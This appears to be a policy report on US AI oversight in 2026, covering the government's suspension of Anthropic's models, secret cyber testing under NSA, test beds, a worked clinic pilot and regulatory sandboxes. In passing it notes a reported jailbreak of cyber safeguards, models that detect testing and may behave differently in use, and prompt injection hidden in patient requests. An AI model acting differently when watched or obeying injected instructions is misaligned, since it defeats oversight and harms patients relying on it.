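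The government has not published the order, so the public knows its reasons mainly through Anthropic. The company said officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyber tasks such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received a detailed written explanation. Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that the company still believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute.

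On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company began restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

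OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's public model was still offline. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts both episodes.

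| | Framework under the order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's means | voluntary agreement | export controls | request to the developer |
| Timing | before release to trusted partners | after launch | at launch |
| Who had access meanwhile | the government | at first no customers, later selected government bodies (Mythos 5 only) | a small group of partners |
| Length | up to 30 days | 19 days | 12 days until clearance |

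Neither episode took place under the framework, which the agencies had not yet finished. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Officials would not release the document or say when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

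The secrecy led to a dispute over public records. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for documents about the framework. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all the content. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Later in September, the two sides reached an agreement on producing records. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the national cyber director's office had refused to hand over key documents despite that agreement.

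### CAISI loses its voice and its directors

The order did not mention CAISI, but on 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo, the Journal attributed the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

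Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to reconsider. In his letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) accepted that NSA had expertise the government needed, but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

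CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks of the newspaper report, and has since released assessments of three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The administration has not explained the pattern, but it fits both Budd's argument about warning businesses and the order's purpose. Attackers can download an open-weight model and find out for themselves what it can do, so a report on one reveals less to them than a report on an unreleased American model. But American buyers and researchers have lost a public source of information about the models they are most likely to use.

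According to ABC News, CAISI's director was dismissed in April, his successor resigned, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

At the same time, White House officials were gaining influence over the centre. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, according to Reuters, citing The Information. Under the October plan, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. That month Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The officials who oversee CAISI are therefore also among those the NSA director consults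 about covered models, which makes CAISI less useful as an outside check on the new system.

### Secrecy and the question of a licence

There are good reasons to keep the cyber test itself secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to score just below the threshold while remaining dangerous in other ways. Detailed results could also show attackers which model to use for a given kind of intrusion and how to set it up. NSA may also want to test models against flaws or methods it must keep secret for other reasons.

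These reasons are much weaker for the framework, which is not classified. The government could publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long a decision takes, and what a developer can do about a mistake, without revealing any of the test tasks. Some of the framework may describe security arrangements that officials should withhold, but they could remove those passages instead of withholding the whole document.

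The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Three large developers saw a draft, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of left- and right-leaning groups has asked for publication. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the records case, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly makes one political party a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the order contains no criteria for trusted partners that would rule it out.

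The think tank mainly argues that the system amounts to a licence. It says that the export controls showed developers what could happen to them, and that OpenAI then accepted a restriction that no law required. Ropes & Gray expected gentler pressure, because when most companies join a voluntary scheme, customers and officials start to treat it as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may damage its reputation.

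Whether the scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The Anthropic case doesn't settle this, because the Commerce Department used a different power, against models that were already on sale and had a reported weakness. OpenAI's experience is better evidence, because the company had a product ready, wanted to release it to everyone, and waited until the government agreed. "De facto licence" is a fair description of that episode. It is unclear whether it also describes the framework adopted in August, because outsiders have not seen the terms and nobody has publicly reported a developer refusing to take part.

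Most of these critics would let the government keep the power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic similarly calls for a statutory process. Under a statute, companies would know the grounds for a restriction in advance and have somewhere to challenge it, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had shut down its products.

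Others think the order is well designed but too weak. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities more than anything else, and that such a benchmark is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in a voluntary scheme: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Making the review mandatory would close only the first gap. Just Security adds that a mandatory system would need to be based on a statute, and that the courts would quickly block one created without it. The case for a mandatory system also assumes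 that the benchmark works, which only the government and perhaps a few companies can judge. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with extensive knowledge of biological weapons could pass unnoticed.

Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks government review before release is itself a mistake. He wrote in May, before the order appeared, about a possible approval process for AI models. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and even its developer cannot predict every failure. In his view, a government certificate would thus give people a false sense of security, and the cost of obtaining one would favour established companies over start-ups. He would rely instead on developers' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs,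 and he cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as proof that companies can act responsibly without a mandate.

His argument about certificates is sound, but it applies better to a verdict of "safe" than to the order's narrower test. If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, the government learns that it has that ability, even though nobody can list everything else the model might do. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for attacks by foreign criminals whom the victims may never identify. His example of Mythos is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic found the danger and acted on it before any government review existed, but it shows only what one company did once. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

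Delay is a more practical objection. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers recently released six models in three months, so 90-day reviews would have overlapped constantly, and they doubted that CAISI had enough staff to conduct them. The 30-day window eases that problem but leaves less time for testing. They still thought the draft order was worth its drawbacks, because the alternative was informal government access, with officials setting the terms case by case. As they had warned, this happened in June, despite the signed order.

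### The agency that sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The order does not clearly give the director both jobs. It tells the Treasury, NSA and CISA to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. A later clause says "the Federal Government" determines whether a particular model meets it. Ropes & Gray and Just Security both interpret the order as having the director decide on individual models. NSA probably does both jobs in practice, because it leads the classified testing and other agencies would struggle to overrule it on a technical question.

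This arrangement has advantages. NSA knows how skilled attackers work, its staff can handle secret material, and a single decision-maker is quicker than a committee. CISA and the White House will also hear the reasons for the decision when they are consulted. But both belong to the same administration as NSA, and the order does not let either of them reverse the decision.

Independent checking matters most near the threshold, where chance alone can change the result. If the threshold were 50 correct answers on 100 independent tasks, a model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run would still reach it nearly one time in five, and a model that solves 55% would fall short about one time in seven. Mistakes in the setup can change scores by more than chance does. CAISI noticed the difference in internet access on SWE-bench Verified only because other evaluators had published their transcripts.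 Outsiders cannot make such comparisons with NSA's results, which are classified.

If the same agency controls both steps, it can also adjust the threshold after seeing a model's score. NSA may commit to the threshold in advance, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the public cannot check whether it does.

NSA also has its own uses for these models. It spies on foreign computer systems, so it can benefit from a model that is good at breaking into them, and the developer of a model designated as covered is invited to share it early. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSA therefore has a reason to set the threshold low, though this does not show that it has done so. NSA also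 has a defensive reason to see dangerous models early, because it protects American networks.

The stakes depend on whether companies can really refuse. If they can, a developer whose model NSA wrongly designates faces at most a 30-day wait, which it could have declined. If they cannot, the same mistake could keep a product off the market, and the developer could not see the test or appeal. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with the government but add outside assessors. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on the work they do. NIST could do this without weakening the test, because saying that a power grid operator qualifies for early access reveals nothing about how NSA measures a model's ability to attack a grid.

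## Test beds for piloting AI in real settings

The tests under Executive Order 14409 measure what a model can do in a laboratory. A hospital, farm or power company considering an AI system also needs to know how the system performs with its own staff, equipment and customers, which test beds can show. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid universities to plan test beds, and the Energy and Defense Departments have opened or announced their own. Much of this work is still at an early stage.

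### What a benchmark cannot show

Benchmark developers choose and tidy the tasks in advance. In daily use, a system also receives blurred photographs, half-finished sentences and requests its designers didn't anticipate. Snow can cover a car's sensors, and a wireless network that runs well at night may slow down when thousands of people leave a stadium. Tests on hidden data, such as those in NIST's AITE program, prevent a model from memorising the answers but don't reproduce these conditions.

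Human behavior is even harder to reproduce. A nurse who distrusts an AI system may ignore a correct warning, and a tired nurse may accept a wrong suggestion, so the system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many patients get the right care.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, describes further limits of controlled tests. Benchmarks do not currently measure the larger systems and working routines that companies build models into. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

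NSF gave similar reasons for its programme in its call for proposals, which appears in NJIT's *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*. The agency said that organisations too often deploy AI systems before anyone understands their effects on users, and that evaluators often test too few cases to generalise from.

### NSF's planning grants

NSF launched its "AI-ready test beds" programme in July 2024 and linked it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It listed risks to security, safety, privacy and fairness among the subjects researchers could study. The call for proposals covered many kinds of site, including power grids, criminal justice, automated farming and healthcare delivery, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Planning Grants to Create AI-Ready Test Beds* (2024). Teams had to adapt an existing test bed for studying AI and its users.

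Each proposal could receive up to $100,000 a year for two years, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Launches Planning Grants for AI Test Platforms*. The grants pay for early data collection, team recruitment, design work and plans for running the site, but a full test bed would need more money.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the programme continued. The AI Action Plan recommended investing in test beds that July, and about two weeks later NSF announced more than $2 million in planning grants, which it presented as a way of carrying out the plan. The winning teams had probably applied under the 2024 call, so the government's description of their research may have changed more than the research itself. *NSF Awards Grants to Universities for AI Test Beds* (Brooks, 2025) reported that the money went to four universities. But NSF presented its four projects as examples,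 and since each proposal was limited to $200,000, the total implies at least ten grants.

| Project | Lead university | Existing site | What the team wants to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartSenseAI Lab | Michigan | Mcity 2.0, for automated vehicles | Self-driving cars and drones on complete journeys, among people and other vehicles |
| STAIRWAI | Rutgers | COSMOS, a programmable wireless network in West Harlem, New York | AI that manages a wireless network |
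| AI4Ag | Cornell | Cornell's agricultural test bed | AI that helps farmers use less water and fertiliser |
| TRACE | Maryland, Baltimore County | none named | AI, robots and sensors for wildfires, earthquakes and storms |

In 2022 NSF gave Mcity $5 million for remote testing of autonomous vehicles, according to the University of Michigan's *$5M to enable remote, next-generation autonomous vehicle testing at Mcity* (2022). CPS-VO's *Mcity 2* describes a design in which developers first try their driving software in a traffic simulator, then move to the physical track, where a real car reacts to a mixture of real and computer-generated road users. This lets a tester stage a near-collision between a real car and a simulated cyclist.

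Mcity also has a two-part safety assessment for vehicles that are about to use public roads. One part tests driving skill, and the other tests how well the vehicle interprets and reacts to surrounding traffic. Mcity used the assessment on an automated shuttle bound for Detroit.

There is no public sign that any of the 2025 grants has yet produced a full test bed, unsurprisingly, since planning takes up to two years. AI Analytics' *Collaborative Research* lists a less publicised grant of $102,399 to the University of Michigan for a test bed in municipal government, which runs until 31 July 2027. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) describes a newer programme that pays for access to computing. Researchers need that too, but it doesn't give users a system to try.

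### Energy and defence sites

The Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. Utilities and their suppliers upload a model that helps plan or run the power grid, and the platform attacks the model. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how likely it is to keep working when something fails. Users can compare several models before choosing one.

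Mjölnir is already in service, unlike most of the NSF projects. But it is less realistic than the test beds in the Action Plan because it tests a model on a separate platform. A utility would still have to find out how its operators respond to the model's false alarms during a storm.

The department is spending far more on its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reports a $320 million investment in December 2025 and a $293 million call for proposals the following March. Mjölnir is part of the mission, but these sums mostly pay for using AI in science, so they are a poor guide to the budget for testing it.

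The Action Plan proposed an "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Defense Department (also called the Department of War), beginning with a study of what the facility would need, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). The department does not appear to have announced that the proving ground is operating.

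In the defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered the defence department to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by 1 April 2026 and to brief Congress by 1 August. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) defines these as isolated computing environments in which staff can try AI tools "without affecting operational systems". "Sandbox" here does not refer to waiving rules. The act also requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

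Some of the physical sites are further along. The U.S. Army invites companies, including those that have never had a government contract, to fly drones at two of its ranges, according to its *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*. The Army also planned a week of tests at Camp Grayling in September 2026 with radio interference like that in Ukraine, which written questions cannot reproduce. Special Operations Command chose a NASA site in Mississippi for testing autonomous systems, but in May 2026 it was still looking for companies to help build the proving ground, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks autonomous warfare proving ground* (2026).

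Meanwhile, the department has weakened its own check on weapons tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The remaining staff told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that they now cover more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The office oversees all kinds of weapons, so the cuts were not aimed at AI, but a new test range adds little assurance if nobody has time to check the results.

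### A pilot in a clinic

Suppose a clinic receives 40 written appointment requests each working day, and two of them, on average, are urgent. A nurse reads every request and decides which patients to see that day. A company offers the clinic an AI triage aid that reads the same requests and marks the ones that seem urgent.

The clinic first writes down the task, which is to find urgent requests, and the comparison, which is with nurses working alone. Before the pilot starts, it therefore has to measure how often nurses miss an urgent request. Two doctors later judge how urgent each request really was, using the patient's records but without seeing what the nurse or the aid decided. This is slow and expensive. Rao and colleagues found that in many other settings nobody has a reliable set of right answers. Suppose the nurses miss 2% of urgent requests.

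The requests contain health information, so the clinic and the company next agree on what the aid receives, who can read it, how long the company keeps it and whether the company may train models on it. The clinic tells patients about the pilot and lets them choose to have only a nurse read their request. Even with names removed, the time and details of a request can identify someone. Organisations can also take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with people, according to one participant in NIST's workshops.

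The company then installs the aid on an isolated system that receives copies of the requests and cannot change appointments or medical records. The clinic needs to be sure that a fault in the aid won't bring down its booking system, but it doesn't need the containment that security agencies recommend for models capable of hacking.

During the trial run, the aid marks every request, but the nurses don't see the marks and work as before, so the aid's mistakes cannot delay anyone's care. However, if the aid marks a request as urgent and the nurse has left it for later, a doctor should look at it the same day, because ignoring a possible emergency to keep the data clean would be indefensible.

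A silent run doesn't show what nurses do with the aid's advice, so supervised use comes next. The nurses see the marks but still make every decision. The clinic uses the aid only on randomly chosen days and compares those days with the rest. If nurses record their own judgement before they see the mark, the clinic can also count how often the aid changed a decision for better or for worse. Supervision works at 40 requests a day, but a nurse with 400 might start approving the marks without reading the requests.

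The clinic has to set its stopping rules before supervised use begins, when nobody has results to defend. It might decide to stop at once if the aid contributes to serious harm, and to pause when nurses using the aid miss a ninth case among the first 200 urgent requests. If nurses still miss 2% of urgent cases, as they did without the aid, the clinic should expect about four misses and would have about a one in 50 chance of pausing by mistake. If they miss 6%, it would have about an 85% chance of pausing.

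After the pilot, the clinic reports the results, good or bad, along with the number of patients who opted out, every pause and every change to the software. Its contract should let it publish without the company's approval, or other clinics may hear only about the successes.

In the last step, the clinic uses the criteria it wrote down at the start to decide whether to widen the pilot or end it. It could widen the pilot by adding a second clinic with older patients or more requests in Spanish, beginning with another silent run. To end the pilot, the clinic switches off the aid, deletes the copied data and makes sure the nurses still have time to do the whole job themselves.

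### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the aid misses no urgent requests during the silent run. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the clinic may have been lucky. If the aid misses a share p of urgent requests and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

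(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the clinic can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same calculation gives the 7% figure for Kimi K3's 41 failed tasks.

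| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one clinic with two urgent requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 years |

Only urgent requests count as trials here, because only they can produce a missed emergency. After 75 working days, the company could truthfully advertise 3,000 requests without a missed emergency. Only about 150 of those requests would have been urgent, though, so the clinic could rule out a miss rate above 2% but not a lower one.

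Ruling out a miss rate above 2% would at least show that the aid is no worse than the nurses, and 15 weeks is a manageable length for a trial. But a good aid would often fail. An aid that misses 1% of urgent requests, half as many as the nurses, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 150. A trial that allows a few misses is fairer but needs more cases to reach the same bound. With one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases.

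The formula also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. If the company replaces the underlying model every six months, a six-year count can never be completed, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Ten clinics could reach 3,000 urgent requests in 30 weeks, but the aid could do badly at one clinic even if the overall figure is good. Developers of self-driving cars simulate dangerous moments because they are rare, and Mcity's design makes this possible. A simulator can produce millions of trials, but it won't reveal a failure caused by something its designers left out.

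### Trying models on USAi

The federal government can pilot AI with its own staff. The General Services Administration (GSA) operates USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try chat tools, code generation and document summaries, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. On 18 March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate the models there. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the work will cover performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows", and will include guidelines for tests before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

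CAISI supplies the methods, and GSA and the agencies do much of the testing. GSA also promises checklists that other agencies can use for their own missions. This arrangement could work well for office tasks, where cases are plentiful and most mistakes are easy to correct. An office that summarises 600 documents a day would run 3,000 trials in a five-day week, but someone would have to read all 3,000 documents to check the summaries.

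The government also has more power as a customer than under CAISI's agreements with developers, because an agency can decline to buy a model that does badly in its own offices. It is hard to judge so far whether agencies will use the results that way. GSA describes the goal as helping agencies to adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence", which hardly allows for a finding that a tool is not worth having. NIST's list of CAISI's news had no results from USAi by December 2026.

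### Monitoring after deployment

A system that passes its pilot can still get worse later. The triage aid might do well in summer and struggle in flu season, or nurses might gradually stop checking it. AI 800-4, which CAISI published in March 2026, is about measuring systems in use. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted this kind of measurement into six categories, which would apply to the clinic roughly as follows.

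| Category | What the clinic might watch |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of urgent requests that the aid misses each month |
| Operations | Breakdowns and delays, especially on busy mornings |
| Human factors | How often nurses overrule the aid, and whether they were right |
| Security | Whether someone can jump the queue by hiding instructions in a request |
| Compliance | Whether the company deletes data when it promised to |
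| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of patients now wait longer than others |

AI 800-4 mostly records what practitioners cannot yet do. They have no agreed baselines and no standard for how far performance may fall before someone has to act. Gradual changes are hard to detect when the right answers arrive months later or never. Pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users. Employees also use AI services on personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor. Good monitoring is expensive, so organisations may skip it unless customers or regulators insist.

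Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems work together. The workshops were not a representative survey, and AI 800-4 doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail. It is still useful for planning a pilot, because a pilot can fill many of the gaps it lists. For example, the clinic will need its record of how nurses performed without the aid as a baseline for years afterwards.

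### Small grants and mixed aims

The NSF programme's most obvious weakness is its budget. A grant of $100,000 a year pays for about one junior researcher, and the $5 million that Mcity received in 2022 equals 25 planning grants of the maximum size. Starting with small grants is reasonable if a second round of funding follows, since NSF is building on existing sites and a cheap planning stage shows which ones deserve more. Planning grants alone will not produce the larger samples that NSF said AI evaluations lacked.

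It is also hard to know how far a result from one site applies elsewhere. Cornell's fields in New York have a different climate and different crops from a cotton farm in Arizona, and West Harlem's tall buildings affect radio signals in ways that a small town's houses don't. This matters less when a test bed reveals a fault, since a car that misreads a wet road in Michigan will probably misread one in Ohio. But a car that drives perfectly in Michigan may still fail in the mountains. Test beds are therefore more useful for finding problems than for certifying that a product is ready for the whole country. Short trials at each new kind of site would help, but they would delay the launch.

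The programmes' mixed aims are a more serious problem. NSF moved from stressing responsible research and the study of risks in 2024 to stressing American leadership and helping researchers to "translate" prototypes "to the market" in 2025, though it still mentioned reliability. The AGORA text of the Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. Commercial aims attract developers, who have little reason to take a product to a test bed that can only embarrass them, and a product that keeps failing is usually bad business as well. But the aims conflict when a pilot disappoints and a team that has promised to bring a product to market must decide whether to stop. Fixing the criteria in advance makes that decision easier, as does giving it to someone who gains nothing from a launch.

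Publishing test-bed results would help too. The Action Plan asks for open results from its regulatory sandboxes but not from its test beds. University researchers will usually want to publish their findings, but a company that tries out a triage aid and quietly withdraws it may not, and the next clinic could then repeat the failed pilot.

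## Regulatory sandboxes: testing under relaxed rules

A test bed is little use to a developer if the law forbids the trial. British hospitals, for example, cannot let an AI system interpret X-rays by itself, because radiation safety regulations require a registered health professional to be legally responsible for each interpretation. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a proposal from the British government's science and technology department, suggests that a regulatory sandbox could lift this requirement for a supervised trial. Sandbox designs in the United States and the EU relax different parts of the law and give different people the power to refuse permission.

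### From application to a decision about the rule

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to 2016, when Britain introduced a sandbox for financial technology companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran it, and other countries copied it.

In the X-ray case, the hospital or the developer would apply and name the rule blocking the trial. The regulator would ask what the rule protects patients from, and whether the trial could protect them another way, perhaps by having a radiologist check a sample of the AI system's reports every day. If it agreed, it would set conditions, such as which scans the system may read and what the hospital must report. It would then supervise the trial until the permission expired on a fixed date. After that, someone would have to decide whether to restore the rule, change it for everyone or extend the trial. Without a decision, the hospital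 would have to switch off a system that may have worked well, which DSIT calls a regulatory "cliff-edge".

Sandboxes can relax the law to different degrees. A waiver suspends the rule for the participant, so a hospital in the sandbox would not be breaking it. In other cases the rule still applies, but the regulator promises not to punish a breach. That promise binds only the regulator, so an injured patient might still be able to rely on the breach in court. In the weakest form, the regulator only advises the company on how it interprets the rules, and the company can still be penalized for breaking them.

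### The American plan and the SANDBOX Act

The AI Action Plan does not specify which rules its proposed sandboxes would relax or for how long. AGORA's text of the plan includes roles in the sandboxes for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and for NIST's evaluation work.

Under the plan, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is to ask the public which rules hinder AI. The answers could identify rules worth examining, but they would be weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary, because companies usually know much more about what a rule costs them than about the accidents it prevents. A sandbox could test their complaints under relaxed rules.

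Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill on 10 September 2025 that would put OSTP in charge of a sandbox covering every federal agency. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) gives the text, which would allow waivers of agencies' regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress expressly required. A company would qualify if its product or production method uses AI even in part, so a food manufacturer with an AI system on one production line could apply. OSTP's director could also request a waiver without a company asking, and any company could then apply to use it.

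An applicant must name each rule it wants waived, describe the foreseeable risks and explain how it would reduce them. The agency that enforces the rule then weighs the benefits against three kinds of risk: health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The definitions are narrow. A health and safety risk is one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or serious illness, so on a strict reading a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone might not count. Economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, which would probably exclude the harm from a wrongly refused loan.

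The agency has 90 days to decide and can request one 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes the agency has no objection and may go ahead. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who can approve the waiver if satisfied that the company has answered the agency's concerns. The White House could therefore overrule the officials who know the rule best, and an understaffed agency could lose its chance to object by missing the deadline.

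A waiver lasts two years and can be renewed four times, for up to ten years. OSTP must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its written agreement. OSTP can revoke a waiver only if the company breaks the agreement, and must first give it at least 30 days to correct the breach. The government's ability to quickly stop a trial that was hurting people would therefore depend on what the agency had written into the agreement.

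The bill does include some protections. Companies must report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and consumers keep their existing rights to sue for damages. Companies must also disclose publicly that the product is being tested and may not work as intended, but a notice on a website is enough, and they don't need consumers' consent to include them in the test.

Each May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The director would also have to list rules that agencies had refused to waive and explain why those should change too. The bill doesn't require a list of rules that the trials had shown to be necessary. A separate annual report would describe any harm to the public, but much of the evidence would come from the companies' own reports, and the bill doesn't require a comparison with companies that still follow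 the waived rules.

Legisletter's *S. 2750* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to Cruz's own committee on the day he introduced it. Cruz told a hearing that day that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that AI companies would have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Companies would still have to follow statutes and any rules that were not waived, but the purpose of a waiver is to free a company from a rule that its competitors must follow. Michael Kratsios, director of OSTP, which would run the programme and decide the appeals, argued at the hearing that innovators need regulatory clarity and certainty, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reported.

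The Center for American Progress' September 2026 report *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's wide definitions support the word "broad", because a growing share of products contain some AI.

Utah already has a sandbox where trials can lead to new rules as well as repeals. Its Office of AI Policy lets companies test products under customised oversight while the office studies where the state might need more regulation (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*).

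### The EU's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one that covers it equally well. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, and the European Parliament's summary gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. According to the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

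Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which Spain had the only running sandbox and 16 countries had not yet announced plans. The Spanish sandbox started with 12 high-risk AI systems, and in December 2025 the authority published guidelines on complying with the Act based on this experience.

In an EU sandbox, the developer and the national authority agree on a plan for developing or testing the system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The AI Act still applies, but under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine a developer for breaching it if the developer keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The developer must still pay for damage to third parties. If the authority finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, it can suspend the test or end it permanently.

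This is closer to a promise not to enforce the rules than to a waiver of them. It gives developers a reason to disclose faults they might otherwise hide from an authority that could fine them.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what happened and what it learned. Other authorities must take the report into account favourably when they check whether the product complies with the Act, which can shorten the process. The report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. Authorities must publish their annual reports on the sandbox, or abstracts of them, and these should cover incidents and lessons, but a hospital may still find nothing on how a particular product performed.

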